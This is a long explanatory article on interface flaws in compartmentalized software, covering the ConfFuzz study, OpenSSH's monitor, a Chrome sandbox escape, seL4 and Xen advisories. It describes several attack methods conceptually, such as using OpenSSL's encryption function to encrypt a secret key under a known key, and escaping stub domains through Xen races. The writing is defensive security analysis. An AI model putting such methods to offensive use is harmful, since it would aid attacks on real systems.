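Lefeuvre and colleagues built ConfFuzz, a fuzzer, to find out how common these flaws are. A fuzzer feeds altered data to software and watches for crashes. Most fuzzers alter data entering a program from outside, but ConfFuzz alters data crossing a boundary within the program. It works on programs that nobody has split yet, so it can estimate what would go wrong if someone split them without securing the new interface.

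The researchers choose a boundary, such as the one between a program and a library, and decide which side is hostile. ConfFuzz then proceeds as follows:

1. It reads the program's debugging information to find the functions at the boundary and the types of data they exchange.
2. It runs the program and intercepts every call across the boundary, including callbacks.
3. It alters some of the data. For example, it replaces pointers with invalid addresses or with pointers to other objects, pushes integers to their limits, and changes bytes in shared objects.
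4. It detects memory errors with a tool called AddressSanitizer, and discards duplicates and cases in which the hostile side damaged only itself.
5. It repeats each crash with fewer alterations, to find the smallest set that causes it.

When ConfFuzz tests a sandbox, it treats the library that the program calls as hostile. It alters the library's return values, the arguments the library passes to callbacks, and shared data. When it tests a safebox, which protects one trusted part from everything else, it treats the caller as hostile and alters call arguments, callback return values, and shared data.

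The study combined 25 applications and 36 interfaces into 39 scenarios, 31 of them sandboxes and eight safeboxes. The scenarios were realistic, since 16 had already served as use cases for 12 compartmentalization frameworks. Only two of those frameworks protect against any of the eight kinds of flaw.

ConfFuzz produced 15,371 crashes, which came down to 629 distinct potential vulnerabilities, 379 in the sandboxes and 250 in the safeboxes. Three scenarios had none. The table counts the potential vulnerabilities by type of impact, and its totals add up to 999 because 224 of them had more than one type.

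| Impact on the victim | Sandboxes | Safeboxes | Total | Of which arbitrary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal read | 246 | 154 | 400 | 289 |
| Illegal write | 124 | 60 | 184 | 122 |
| Illegal execution | 12 | 3 | 15 | 7 |
| Misuse of the memory allocator | 24 | 78 | 102 | Not assessed |
| Use of a null pointer | 195 | 103 | 298 | Not assessed |

"Arbitrary" means that the attacker can probably choose the address. ConfFuzz tests this by slightly raising or lowering the altered value and checking whether the faulty address changes with it. More than three quarters of the scenarios had at least one illegal write. Every safebox had at least one arbitrary read, which is serious because a safebox is usually meant to keep a secret.

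### Complicated objects matter more than the number of calls

Lefeuvre and colleagues found almost no correlation (below 0.1 in magnitude) between the number of functions in an interface and the number of flaws. For example, the Apache web server has a module that uses a library called libmarkdown to convert Markdown, a simple text format. Developers could put the boundary around either the module or the library and get comparable protection. ConfFuzz found 71 flaws in the module's interface, which has one function, but only 13 in the library's, which has four.

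The difference is in what crosses the boundary. Apache gives the module a structure of more than 75 fields that describes the web request. Over 60 percent of the fields are pointers, many of them to other structures such as memory pools, server data and locks. Module interfaces expose a program's internals like this for speed and flexibility. The library has no access to those internals, so a compromised library has much less to corrupt.

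The libxml2 library's functions for writing XML files are at the other extreme. The researchers tested all 47 and found no flaws. The program sends data to the library and relies on nothing it gets back. The su command uses its audit library in the same way, to record log entries, and ConfFuzz found no flaws there either.

An interface that only sends data protects the sender from corruption, but the sender still has to be careful about what it sends. For example, a compromised audit library can't corrupt su, but it can read every log entry that su sends. The researchers conclude that no interface flaws are possible in these cases, which goes too far because their own definitions count leaks as flaws.

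The study directly measured the relationship between interface size and flaws, and found none. The researchers didn't score the complexity of objects and correlate it with flaws, so the claim about complicated objects rests on their examination of the crashes and on comparisons such as the one between Apache's two boundaries. These comparisons are still persuasive because they hold the task nearly constant. For a reviewer, listing every field of every object that crosses the interface and checking what the other side does with each one would probably be more useful than counting calls.

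The review also has to follow data past the first component that receives it. In one test of curl, a file-transfer program, the hostile component was the library that handles the HTTP/2 protocol. That library never calls the encryption library, but curl forwarded its corrupted data to the encryption library, which crashed. About a third of the sandbox scenarios had more than one victim in this way.

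### Extracting a key from OpenSSL

OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, is a popular candidate for a safebox because it holds private keys. Some designs isolate the whole library, while others isolate only the internal functions that use keys, which leaves less code inside the protected part. Lefeuvre and colleagues extracted keys from both kinds of design, needing only a single flaw each time.

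When the whole library is isolated, the application still passes it pointers to a large settings structure. The library's function for changing options in this structure modifies whatever is at the address the caller supplies, so a compromised application can use it to read or change the library's memory. The structure also contains the addresses of functions for the library to run, so an attacker who forges the structure can choose what code runs inside the safebox.

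The smaller design's encryption function takes the addresses of the input, the output and the key. An attacker who controls the caller can pass the secret key's address as the input, along with the address of a key the attacker knows. The function then encrypts the secret key with the known key, and the attacker can decrypt the result. A check for malformed data would miss this attack because all the addresses point to real memory and the function works as designed.

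Lefeuvre and colleagues think the key functions need a new interface. The safebox would keep its own record of where valid keys are and reject any input or output that overlaps them. OpenSSH's designers adopted this kind of rule when they let the unprivileged child request a signature but never the host key. Developers can enforce such a rule much more easily through an interface they design around a secret than through one inherited from an undivided program.

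The study also found a flaw in sudo that matters even when the program isn't split into separate components. The researchers treated sudo's password-checking code as a safebox, and ConfFuzz reported an illegal read. The code read and then changed the ninth byte of the password, even when the password was too short to have one. Anyone could trigger this by typing a short password. The flaw was about a decade old and was assigned CVE-2022-43995.

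Nginx, a widely used web server with privilege separation, provides an example. Its worker processes handle network traffic, and a more privileged master process supervises them. If a worker crashes, the master releases any locks the worker held in shared memory. An attacker who controls a worker can corrupt a lock and then crash the worker, which makes the master write to an address the attacker has chosen. The impact is low because the master overwrites only bytes that match the worker's process number. The flaw was about a decade old and was in a feature meant to make the server more reliable.

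### What a count of 629 does not prove

A crash shows that corrupted data reached an operation that couldn't handle it, but not that an attacker could take over the victim. Many of the 629 flaws involve null pointers, which usually only crash the program, and OpenSSH's form of privilege separation was never meant to prevent that. Even an arbitrary write may be hard to exploit, as in Nginx. Lefeuvre and colleagues built working attacks for only a few cases, and they rightly call the rest potential vulnerabilities.

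The count is also incomplete. ConfFuzz doesn't look for either kind of leak or for data that changes after it is checked, and it only partly detects out-of-order calls and corrupted locks. The flaws it found belong to four of the eight subclasses. It also tests only the functions that the program calls during a particular run, which in one scenario was 3 of 72. If ConfFuzz reports no flaws in an interface, the interface may be sound or may have barely been tested.

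Most of the tested boundaries were places where a program could be split, with no checks yet in place. The results are a good estimate of what happens when developers add a boundary without otherwise changing the code, but they don't measure how often flaws occur in an interface like OpenSSH's, which was designed to guard against an untrusted component.

*CIVSCOPE* (Chien, Bădoiu and colleagues, 2023) analyzes source code without running it, looking for every path from an interface's arguments to the memory operations they can influence. In the Linux kernel, 68 of 648 core interfaces and 395 of 4,394 driver interfaces had at least one such path. Almost half the paths contained no condition that could act as a check.

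This method, by contrast, may report paths that are impossible to reach in practice. It also covers only memory operations, so it would miss harmful requests that don't corrupt memory. Still, it found no such path in about nine interfaces in ten. Chien and colleagues suggest using the results to decide where to place a boundary, which is easier than repairing a bad one later.

### OpenSSH's monitor since 2015

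OpenSSH's monitor is a better test of a careful interface because its designers expected hostile requests from the start. Researchers have still found flaws in how it handles these requests.

CVE-2015-6563 was a flaw in how OpenSSH used PAM, a system that lets administrators plug different login checks into Unix programs. The monitor had already received and validated a user name when the child asked it to start PAM, but the child's request also included a user name. The monitor passed the name in the request to PAM without comparing the two. An attacker who had taken control of the child and had an account on the machine could pass PAM's check with their own password, then log in to someone else's account. Both names were valid, and the flaw involved no memory error. OpenSSH 7.0 fixed it by removing the name from the PAM request, since the monitor already had it.

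Confusion over user names can also arise when a PAM module changes the name during a login. The OpenSSH (2026) notes for version 10.3 describe a bug, introduced in the 10.2 series, that could then leave PAM using a different name from the rest of the server.

The 2016 flaw, which Debian (2016) lists as CVE-2016-10012, was in the memory that the monitor shared with the child for compressing data. According to OpenSSH's *release 7.4* (2016), some compilers could remove the checks that kept accesses within bounds. Compilers delete a check when the rules of the language let them assume it can never fail, so an auditor could see a correct-looking check in the source code even though it was missing from the running program. An attacker would have had to take control of the child first, and could then have attacked the monitor through the shared memory.

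Compression before login had been off by default for more than ten years, but the child could reach the shared-memory code even when it was off. OpenSSH ended this risk of data corruption by removing the feature from the server, 13 years after the interface's designers had published their design. The same release made the monitor enforce the order of login requests more strictly and reject requests for login methods that the administrator had disabled. It also closed a possible leak of parts of the host's private key into the memory of child processes, although nobody had seen this happen with keys of normal size.

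Both monitor flaws required an attacker to capture the child first, so the split still made an attack harder. CVE-2024-6387 didn't require that step. If a client failed to log in within the time limit, normally 120 seconds, a signal interrupted the server and triggered a function to handle the timeout. A Qualys advisory quoted by Gentoo explains that this function called others that aren't safe to run during an interruption. Those functions could start while the same code was halfway through changing its own data. An attacker who got the timing right could run code as root without an account.

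Privilege separation didn't contain the regreSSHion flaw in OpenSSH because the vulnerable code ran with full privileges and outside the sandbox, as Unit 42 explains. Qualys' *The regreSSHion Bug* calls it the first OpenSSH vulnerability in nearly two decades to let an unauthenticated attacker take over the server as root. Solar Designer (2024), in *Re*, identifies it as a 2006 bug that developers had reintroduced.

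Exploiting the OpenSSH flaw took six to eight hours of continuous connections on average under laboratory conditions, according to OpenSSH's *release 9.8* (2024), and at the time researchers had demonstrated the attack only on 32-bit Linux systems. But a reviewer who examined only the messages between child and monitor would have missed the flaw. The privileged side also responds to timeouts, signals and crashes, and an outsider can cause some of these.

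Since then, OpenSSH's developers have divided the server into more programs. In release 9.8, they moved the handling of each connection into a separate program, sshd-session, so the program that waits for connections no longer needs any code for the SSH protocol. They also removed the last support for running without privilege separation, which had been mandatory since release 7.5. Release 10.0 added a login program, sshd-auth, which unloads when the login is complete.

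This arrangement still has a privileged monitor. The August 2026 notes from OpenSSH (2026) refer to sshd-session acting as the monitor after login. Each program contains less code that an attacker could misuse and inherits no leftover data from its parent, but there are more interfaces between programs. For example, the server now has to send its configuration from one program to another, and in release 10.4 the developers reworked much of the configuration code so that the configuration could be passed more exactly.

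### A Windows handle that crossed Chrome's sandbox

Web browsers apply privilege separation to much larger programs than an SSH server. In Chrome, a sandboxed renderer process with few rights interprets each web page. When the renderer needs something that it may not do itself, it sends a request to the browser process, which acts as its broker by carrying out permitted requests.

In March 2025 Google fixed a Chrome flaw that let attackers cross this boundary on Windows. MITRE's *CVE-2025-2783* (2025) describes it as an incorrect handle in Mojo, which Chrome's processes use to exchange messages. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chrome Zero-Day Actively Exploited in Attacks by Mem3nt0 mori*, the security company Kaspersky traced it to the treatment of pseudo handles and found that attackers could use it to run code in the browser process. Before the fix, attackers had used the flaw against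 universities, research centers, banks and government agencies, mostly in Russia and Belarus.

An ordinary Windows handle refers to one object, but a pseudo handle is a fixed number that stands for "the current process" or "the current thread", so its meaning depends on which process uses it. The number for the current thread refers to the renderer's own thread when the renderer uses it, but if the browser process uses the same number, it refers to one of the browser's threads, which the renderer should never be able to control.

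A pseudo handle defeats the usual protection of passing handles instead of names, because it is a name that the deputy looks up with its own rights, as Hardy's compiler did. The code that receives handles must therefore reject any value that isn't a real handle. This check is easy to overlook, and Firefox's developers later found a related flaw in their browser.

### Remedies, and what each leaves open

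No single defense covers all eight kinds of flaw, so a reviewer needs to know which ones each defense covers. The table summarizes five common defenses.

| Remedy | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Copying data before checking it | Changes after the check | Missing or incorrect checks |
| Enforcing the order of calls | Requests out of turn | Harmful data in a request that arrives in turn |
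| RLBox | Pointers outside the sandbox, and use of sandbox data that nobody has checked | Incorrect checks, leaks of confidential data, corrupted locks |
| CHERI | Forged pointers and access out of bounds | Leaks, call order, corrupted locks, harmful use of valid pointers |
| Simpler messages | Flaws in whatever the designers remove | Flaws in what remains |

If two compartments share memory, the privileged side should copy the data into private memory, check the copy, and then use only the copy. A compromised helper can still change the original, but not the data the privileged side uses. Copying takes time, so many frameworks share memory instead, but short messages like OpenSSH's take little time to copy. Lefeuvre and colleagues add that the code should check the data before doing anything else with it. About 42 percent of the crashes in their study needed more than one alteration. In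 many of these, the hostile component first returned an error code, which sent the program into error-handling code that used another corrupted value.

The privileged side has to check that the helper's requests arrive in a valid order. OpenSSH's monitor does this by keeping a list of valid requests for each stage of a login. An ordinary library usually just documents the correct order and relies on its callers to follow it, so developers have to add code that records which calls have already been made. Callbacks make this harder because the privileged side may call back into the helper while handling one request, and the helper can then make another request before the first has finished. Lefeuvre and colleagues saw this with ImageMagick and the libpng library. The simplest defense is to finish each request before accepting the next and to allow no callbacks in between, but many existing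 interfaces can't work that way.

RLBox is a framework that came out of work to isolate libraries inside Firefox's renderer. A C++ program that uses it gives every value from a sandboxed library a type that marks the value as untrusted. The compiler rejects any code that uses such a value before it has been checked. RLBox can do some checks automatically, such as making sure that a pointer leads only into the sandbox's own memory. The programmer has to write the others.

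RLBox turns a forgotten check into a compiler error, but it doesn't verify that the check is correct. A program could confirm that a user name is well formed and still accept the wrong user, as OpenSSH's monitor did in 2015. RLBox also depends on C++ types, so it doesn't suit programs written in plain C, such as OpenSSH and the Linux kernel.

**CHERI** is a processor design that replaces ordinary pointers with hardware capabilities, much like the unforgeable tickets that Hardy proposed. Each capability records which part of memory it covers and what its holder may do there, and software can't create one from a plain number. With CHERI, a captured library in ImageMagick couldn't have invented an address to write to. CHERI would also stop a caller from passing the location of OpenSSL's secret key as ordinary input, unless the program had given the caller a usable pointer to it.

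*A Security Analysis of CheriBSD and Morello Linux* (2026) points out that the compartments can all use one address space, so passing data between them adds very little overhead. But this also makes it easy to share too much. *Biting the CHERI bullet* (2025), which examines developers' experience of moving defense software to CHERI, warns that C++ objects shared between compartments can leak a program's internal state into a library. It adds that such weaknesses could contribute to a false sense of security because CHERI is so effective against ordinary memory errors. CHERI also can't detect that a valid pointer refers to the wrong customer's record.

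Another remedy is to simplify the messages between the helper and the privileged side. OpenSSH's developers removed a user name from a message in 2015 and an entire compression feature in 2016, and neither repair added a check to maintain. Designers can also have the privileged side allocate the memory for results, so that it always has the correct size, or replace a complicated object with an index number that only the privileged side can interpret. Simplifying messages is the most generally useful of the five remedies because it also helps against flaws that no tool can recognize. But it often requires a redesign, which few developers who split an existing program have planned for.

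Lefeuvre and colleagues advise compartments not to share the C library's structure for an open file, which contains pointers and is easy to corrupt. They propose that each compartment instead receive the file's path and open the file itself. But if the helper chooses the path and the privileged side opens it, this recreates Hardy's confused deputy. Passing a file descriptor avoids both problems, because the kernel keeps the details of the open file and neither compartment can corrupt them.

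### Automated repairs and proofs

Writing checks by hand is slow, and researchers have begun to automate it. Hu, Sun and Olivier (2026), in *Compartmentalization-Aware Automated Program Repair*, combine ConfFuzz with a large language model. When ConfFuzz finds a flaw, the system gives the model information on which compartment is hostile and how the bad data travels through the program. The model proposes a patch, and ConfFuzz attacks the interface again to test it. If the patch fails, the process repeats.

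In one example, FFmpeg, a video-processing program, runs its decoding library in a sandbox. FFmpeg asks the library for a description of its configuration and receives a pointer to the text. If a compromised library returns a null pointer, FFmpeg crashes. Checking only for null is not enough, because the library could cause the same crash by returning another invalid address. A full repair has to confirm that the address is usable and that the text ends where it should. Language models' training data contains little compartmentalized software, so without more information they tend to misjudge where the check belongs and what it should cover.

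Hu and colleagues describe this as work in progress and have tested it on one sample flaw. They consider only corrupted data and one hostile compartment at a time. A patch that passes ConfFuzz's tests may still leak data or allow data to change after it has been checked, because ConfFuzz doesn't test for either. The method could save a great deal of routine work, but a person would still have to review the interface for flaws the fuzzer can't detect.

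Mathematical proofs can cover every possible input, which a fuzzer can't. *Blame-aware Recomposition for Secure Compilation Proofs of Low-Level Compartment Isolation* (2026) aims to prove that if compromised compartments can break a safety property of the compiled program, then hostile compartments could already have broken it in the source program. A reviewer could then reason about the source code alone, but if that code accepts a harmful request, the compiled program will accept it too. The guarantee also treats a compartment as possibly compromised once it does something the language leaves undefined, so a monitor with a bug like OpenSSH's in 2016 could lose its protection.

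*Griotte* (2026) covers calls between compartments that use hardware capabilities. It proves that if a compartment's access to its own code and data is safe to share with an attacker, then the functions it offers are safe for other compartments to call. This result is useful for helpers, which should hold nothing secret. The privileged side usually doesn't meet the condition because it holds data that isn't safe to share, such as private keys. Someone still has to prove that its particular functions don't reveal or misuse what it holds.

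## Hypervisors: when the device model or a management domain is captured

A helper with few rights and a flawless interface can still escape through a kernel bug, as OpenSSH's designers acknowledged in 2003. Containers on one machine also share a kernel, as do Android's media processes.

The kernel is also a large target. Linux is monolithic, meaning its file systems, network protocols and device drivers all run with full privilege in the same memory, so a bug in any of them can give an attacker control of the whole machine. The alternative is a microkernel, which applies privilege separation to the operating system itself. It does little more than keep programs apart and pass messages between them. The file system, drivers and other services run outside it as separate programs called servers.

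### What a microkernel would have contained

Biggs, Lee and Heiser (2018), in *The Jury Is In*, tried to measure how much this helps. According to SensorsTechForum's *verified microkernel cure all linux vulnerabilities*, they took every critical Linux kernel flaw listed in the public CVE catalogue in 2017 and checked whether a microkernel design would have prevented the attack or made it less severe. The table combines figures from the abstract with those from the paper's conclusion, which Slashdot's *Linux Study Argues Monolithic OS Design Leads To Critical Exploits* quotes. The categories overlap.

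| Result in a microkernel system | Share of critical Linux flaws |
|---|---|
| No longer critical | 96% |
| Low severity at most | 57% |
| Eliminated, if the microkernel is formally verified | 40% |
| Eliminated, even without verification | 29% |

Most of the benefit comes from the structure, and verification raises the share of flaws eliminated by another 11 percentage points. But 39 percent of the flaws end up with a severity between low and critical, so an attacker would still gain something useful from them.

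The study is a thought experiment about how each Linux flaw would play out in a different system. Its authors had a stake in the answer, since Heiser helped create seL4, the verified microkernel they use as their example. They also counted only Linux's flaws, though a microkernel system would have its own, especially at the interfaces between servers. Developers who moved Linux's drivers into servers without redesigning their interfaces would keep the unsafe paths that Chien and colleagues found in some of them.

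Severity also depends on which programs use the captured server. A captured file server can't access the memory of a program that never stores files, but it can return false data to every program that does. Biggs and colleagues are probably right about the direction of the effect, but the exact percentages are less certain.

### What seL4's proofs cover

A small kernel can still have serious bugs. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, points to critical vulnerabilities in three commercial microkernel systems, QNX, INTEGRITY and Lynx. But a microkernel typically has about a thousandth as much code as a monolithic kernel, which makes a mathematical proof feasible. The central proof about seL4 shows that the kernel's code does what its specification requires, so no input can make it overrun a buffer or follow a bad pointer, because the specification allows neither. Further proofs show that the specified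 kernel stops one program from reading or changing another's memory unless the system's designer has granted the right to do so.

These results assume that the processor behaves as the model describes, that the designer hands out the initial rights correctly, and that devices that write directly to memory are restrained separately. Some assembly and start-up code lies outside the proof, so people have to check it by other means. The proofs don't rule out leaks through timing. They also don't cover the servers, so a verified kernel will deliver a harmful request from a captured server to another server that fails to check it.

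Proofs like these are out of reach for Linux. In the blog post *microkernels really do improve security* (microkerneldude, 2018), Heiser puts the original verification at about 12 person-years, with many more since. That is two to three times the effort of building a similar system with ordinary quality assurance. He says the effort grows with the square of the code size. If so, a kernel a thousand times larger would take a million times the work. He also claims that only a verified microkernel can provide security, which is hard to reconcile with his own study, where an unverified microkernel eliminates 29 percent of the critical flaws.

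### Why a virtual machine needs helpers

An organization that depends on Linux can run several copies of it in separate virtual machines, or guests. Each guest has its own kernel, so exploiting a kernel flaw gives an attacker control of only one guest. To reach the others, the attacker has to get through the hypervisor, which offers its guests far fewer operations than Linux offers its processes. For this reason, Wiz recommended virtual machines rather than containers alone for separating cloud customers.

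The guests still share a processor. In May 2026, a processor flaw affected Qubes OS, a desktop operating system that keeps a user's activities in separate virtual machines called qubes. *Qubes Security Bulletin 113* (2026) describes the flaw, which can make instructions run with a higher privilege than they should have on AMD's Zen 2 processors. An attacker could try to use it to get from an ordinary program to the kernel inside a qube, defeating any sandbox there, and also to break the isolation between qubes by compromising Qubes OS itself.

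Hypervisors also need helpers. An operating system is written to use disks, network cards and a clock, but a guest has none of its own, so software called a device model imitates them. The most common device model is QEMU, which can imitate decades' worth of hardware and has to interpret whatever the guest sends. One of its best-known flaws, VENOM, was in the code for a floppy disk controller, which hardly anyone still used when researchers disclosed the flaw in 2015. Other helpers drive the real hardware and create or configure guests.

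Xen, the hypervisor beneath Qubes OS, has several kinds of guest, and they need different amounts of help:

- An HVM guest runs an unmodified operating system and needs a device model.
- A PV guest runs an operating system whose developers have adapted it to call the hypervisor instead of using hardware, so it normally needs no device model.
- A PVH guest combines adapted software with the processor's support for virtualization, and also does without QEMU.

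### Control domains, driver domains and stub domains

In Xen, every virtual machine is a domain, and the first to start is the control domain, or dom0, which creates and manages the others. Xen Project's *Support statement for this release* describes dom0 as "all powerful" under the default policy. An attacker who controls dom0 controls every guest, so any helper that runs there with full privilege is as trusted as the hypervisor.

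A driver domain runs the driver for a physical device, such as a network card, in place of dom0 and shares the device with other guests. This needs an IOMMU, hardware that limits which memory a device can access. Without one, an attacker who controlled the driver could make the card overwrite the hypervisor. Xen Project warns that hardware limitations make it generally unsafe to give a physical device to a completely untrusted guest, but it still sees a significant benefit in moving drivers out of dom0.

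A captured driver domain can also attack the guests it serves through the guests' own drivers. Xen Project fully supports Linux's guest drivers for disks and networking. But Linux's guest drivers for virtual screens, keyboards, USB and sound trust the driver domain, as do the Windows drivers for disks and networking. Xen Project doesn't treat bugs that a hostile driver domain could exploit in those drivers as security vulnerabilities. A reviewer should therefore draw an arrow from the driver domain to any guest that uses these drivers.

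A stub domain is a small virtual machine that runs the device model for one guest. Qubes OS gives one to every HVM qube, including sys-net, which holds the network card, and sys-usb, which handles USB devices.

### Three places to run a device model

The device model reads and writes its guest's memory, so an attacker who captures it controls that guest. An attacker who already controlled the guest's kernel gains no new power over the guest. Where the device model runs affects only what else the attacker can reach.

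| Where the device model runs | What a captured device model can reach | What the attacker must break next to control the host |
|---|---|---|
| In dom0, with full privilege | Everything | Nothing |
| In dom0, as a confined process | Its own guest, and whatever dom0's kernel still lets the process do | Dom0's kernel, another program in dom0, or the hypervisor |
| In a stub domain | Its own guest, and the hypervisor calls open to stub domains | The hypervisor, or a more privileged helper that serves the stub domain |

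The confined process has given up its user's rights and most of its view of the file system, but it still makes system calls to dom0's Linux kernel, so the problem of the shared kernel remains. A stub domain has its own kernel. An attacker who captures that kernel as well can make any hypercall the stub domain is allowed to make, but gains no access to dom0.

Xen Project also gives the two arrangements different levels of security support. It supports stub domains, but it won't treat a flaw in a Linux stub domain as a security issue if the flaw affects only the stub domain or its own guest, and it doesn't promise to protect a stub domain from a hostile driver domain. It labels the confinement of device models in dom0 a technology preview. If a bug kept QEMU from giving up its user's rights, the project wouldn't issue an advisory, reasoning that QEMU would have kept those rights without the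 feature too. Administrators who rely on this confinement therefore have to check that it is in effect, much as Linux administrators had to check OpenSSH's sandbox before release 10.4.

### XSA-77: management calls opened without review

Xen's developers have also tried to divide dom0's management work among other domains, which the Xen Project calls disaggregation. Version 4.3 introduced a way to let other domains make management calls that only dom0 could make before. For example, a domain might be able to create and destroy guests but have no access to their disks.

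Xen Project's *Disaggregated domain management security status* (2013, advisory XSA-77) reports that programmers had written the code behind Xen's management calls for a fully privileged caller, and that nobody had reviewed it before Xen opened it to "supposedly-only-semi-privileged" domains. The problem affected most of the calls that manage a domain and all of the calls that manage the whole system. A domain with partial management rights might be able to stop the entire host or gain full control of it.

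The advisory's examples are ordinary programming shortcuts. Several calls let the caller request an operation that takes long enough to stall the host. One could return uninitialized data along with a guest's saved state. Another copied new debug register values into place before verifying them, so an error between the two steps could leave unverified values for the processor to load. None of this mattered while dom0 was the only caller, because dom0 is allowed to stop the host and read any guest's memory anyway. Each shortcut became a vulnerability when callers other than dom0 were allowed, although the code had stayed the same, much as Hardy's compiler became a confused deputy.

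The Xen Project exempted stub device models and driver domains, saying that they don't rely on the affected calls and that it believed they provided the intended security. It also listed four domain-management calls as safe because they had been written "with semi-trusted callers in mind". All four connect a guest to physical devices, and other domains could already use them before version 4.3.

### How the exemption and the safe list held up

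Xen Project later declared more of the calls safe. In March 2015, the project's *Certain domctl operations may be abused to lock up the host* withdrew that assurance for a few of them, after Andrew Cooper of Citrix found that a caller could use them to lock up the host.

Jan Beulich, a Xen developer at SUSE and one of the two people whose discoveries had prompted the 2013 advisory, proposed a stricter rule in *XSA-77* (Beulich, 2016). He wanted to stop issuing advisories for heavily disaggregated systems, which no one seemed to use. The documentation then listed 34 domain-management calls as unsafe and treated the rest as safe. He proposed listing only the safe ones, which were the original four. This is a better default because unreviewed calls then count as unsafe.

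The discussion exposed a problem with the exemption for stub domains, which the project had granted in 2013 on the grounds that they did not use the unsafe calls. Another developer, Wei Liu, pointed out that QEMU uses one of the 34 unsafe calls to set how the processor caches a guest's video memory, even in stub domains. Beulich agreed that the call had problems, including that nothing limited how many memory ranges a caller could add. He observed that XSA-77 had classed the call as unsafe all along, which implied that stub domains using it were unsafe too. Apparently nobody had compared the list of unsafe calls with the calls that QEMU actually made.

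In June 2026 one of the original four calls, ioport_mapping, also turned out to be unsafe. It lets a device model connect a guest's I/O ports, the numbered channels through which software talks to devices, to ports on the real machine. Xen keeps these connections in a linked list and reads it whenever the guest uses a port. Beulich explains in *x86/HVM* that stub domains can make this call, so Xen can't assume that the list stays the same while it is reading. But Xen had been reading the list without a lock.

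According to Xen Project's *x86 HVM I/O port list traversal* (2026), a device model could use this flaw to crash the whole host, and the project couldn't rule out leaks or a full takeover. Qubes OS's *Qubes Security Bulletin 115* (2026) confirms that sys-net and sys-usb were vulnerable in the default configuration. The flaw has existed since at least Xen 3.2, released in 2008, so it was already present when the 2013 advisory listed the call as safe. Developers may well have designed a call with semi-trusted callers in mind and still have missed a flaw.

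### What a captured device model could do to Xen in 2026

The Xen Project published several more flaws of this kind in June and July 2026. The table lists five that a captured device model could exploit.

| Advisory | Error in Xen | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| XSA-491 | Reads the list of port connections while the device model can change it | Host crash, with leaks or takeover not ruled out |
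| XSA-492 | Doesn't share a system-wide lock fairly | Stalled host |
| XSA-502 | Deletes a guest's memory-layout data while the device model can still request it | Host crash or leaks, possibly takeover |
| XSA-505 | Checks the state of a notification feature without holding the right lock | Host crash, with takeover not ruled out from a PV stub domain |
| XSA-506 | Doesn't check that the device model supplied every buffer an operation needs | Leaked data, possibly from other guests |

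Three of the five, XSA-491, XSA-502 and XSA-505, are races, in which two operations interfere because they run at the same time. They fall under timing flaws in Lefeuvre and colleagues' classification, a class their fuzzer mostly can't find. Testing Xen's interface only with malformed values would probably have missed all three.

XSA-502 has the worst stated outcome, because the device model may be able to gain the host's privileges (Xen Project, *vNUMA domain cleanup may race other operations*, 2026). It concerns vNUMA, a feature that tells a guest which parts of its memory are closest to which processors. Beulich's patch note *vNUMA* (2026) explains that by default only dom0 can make the call that sets this information, but a device model in a stub domain or a confined process can make the call that reads it. If it does so while Xen is destroying the guest, Xen may use data that it has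 already deleted. The attack is possible only through guests with vNUMA enabled.

As with OpenSSH's monitor, designing Xen's device-model interface for hostile callers made flaws less likely but did not rule them out. XSA-506 is a flaw in the calls that Xen's developers designed for device models that an attacker might control. The caller passes a set of buffers with each request, and some of the code assumed that the set was complete. Xen Project's *correct buffer checks for DM_OP hypercalls* (2026) explains that when buffers were missing, Xen could use leftover data from its stack, where it keeps temporary values. A device model could learn some of that data, which might belong to other guests.

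XSA-505 shows that the type of guest a helper runs in can increase the damage it can do. The flaw can make Xen follow a null pointer while handling event channels, its notification system. The consequences depend on the guest type, according to *Note d'Information No. 2026/VULN798* (2026), a reproduction of the advisories by CERT-Renater, the security team of France's academic network. An HVM guest can crash Xen. A PV guest can probably do the same, but the Xen project doesn't rule out memory corruption or a takeover. This is probably because a PV guest controls the low memory addresses, including address zero, that Xen uses while working for that guest.

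Qubes OS has no PV qubes by default, but its stub domains run in PV mode. An attacker who moves from an HVM qube into its stub domain can therefore exploit the same flaw in a more dangerous way.

Qubes OS's *Qubes Security Bulletin 116* (2026) stresses that an attacker must find and exploit a separate vulnerability in QEMU before exploiting XSA-506, or XSA-505 from a stub domain. Someone attacking sys-net over a wireless network would need to break into the qube's own software, then QEMU, and then Xen.

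The extra step is worth having, but the three obstacles aren't as independent as they look. An attacker who knows of a QEMU flaw can wait until a Xen flaw becomes public, then use both against anyone who hasn't updated. Qubes OS tests its fixes for up to two weeks before they reach the stable repository, and users have to restart dom0 for them to take effect.

### Is a split ever worse?

In 2013, the Xen Project accepted that these flaws reduce the benefit of disaggregation, but said that security would be "no worse than a non-disaggregated design". It repeated this in 2015. In its 2026 advisories XSA-491 and XSA-506, it went further and described stub domains as still better than running QEMU in dom0.

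For an attacker inside an HVM guest, the 2026 cases support both claims. If QEMU runs in dom0 with full privilege, one QEMU flaw gives the attacker control of the host. If QEMU runs in a stub domain, the attacker also needs a Xen flaw. Moving QEMU back to dom0 would stop XSA-506 from counting as a vulnerability, but only because QEMU would then have legitimate access to everything the flaw could leak. The Xen Project makes this point and tells users not to switch.

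The argument assumes that the alternative is to put the same exposed code in dom0. That is realistic for QEMU, since an HVM guest needs a device model somewhere, but less so for management domains. Suppose a company wants each department to create and delete its own virtual machines. If it believes that partial management rights are safe, it may give a management domain to people it would never have allowed into dom0. Without disaggregation, those people would have had no management rights, so the XSA-77 flaws leave the company worse off than if it had never split dom0.

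One of the 2026 flaws also seems to contradict the claim directly, at least for availability. Management calls share a system-wide lock that keeps certain operations from running at the same time. According to Xen Project's *domctl lock open to abuse*, Xen takes this lock for some operations before it checks the caller's permission, but only if the system uses Flask, the security module through which administrators delegate management calls to other domains. A caller whom Xen would refuse can therefore compete for the lock and may stall a more privileged domain. Flask makes fine-grained separation possible, but enabling it exposes the host to callers that the simpler default policy rejects before Xen takes the lock.

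The project's handling of bugs also puts disaggregated systems at a disadvantage. Since 2013 its security team has intended to treat flaws in the excluded calls as ordinary bugs and discuss them in public if their only effect is to remove the benefit of the split. Administrators who depend on that benefit get no advance notice or advisory, while attackers can read about the flaws on the public mailing list. The policy is reasonable for a configuration that hardly anyone uses, but its boundary has less support than the one around a stub domain. Current documentation still excludes many delegated calls from security support and refers readers to XSA-77.

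### pygrub: a helper that the developers stopped trusting

Xen's clearest recent success involves pygrub, a small program that helps a PV guest start by copying the guest's kernel from its disk so that dom0 can load it. To find the kernel, pygrub has to parse the disk's file system, where the guest can write anything. Pygrub ran in dom0 as root, so an attacker in a guest needed only one bug in its file-system code to take over the whole host.

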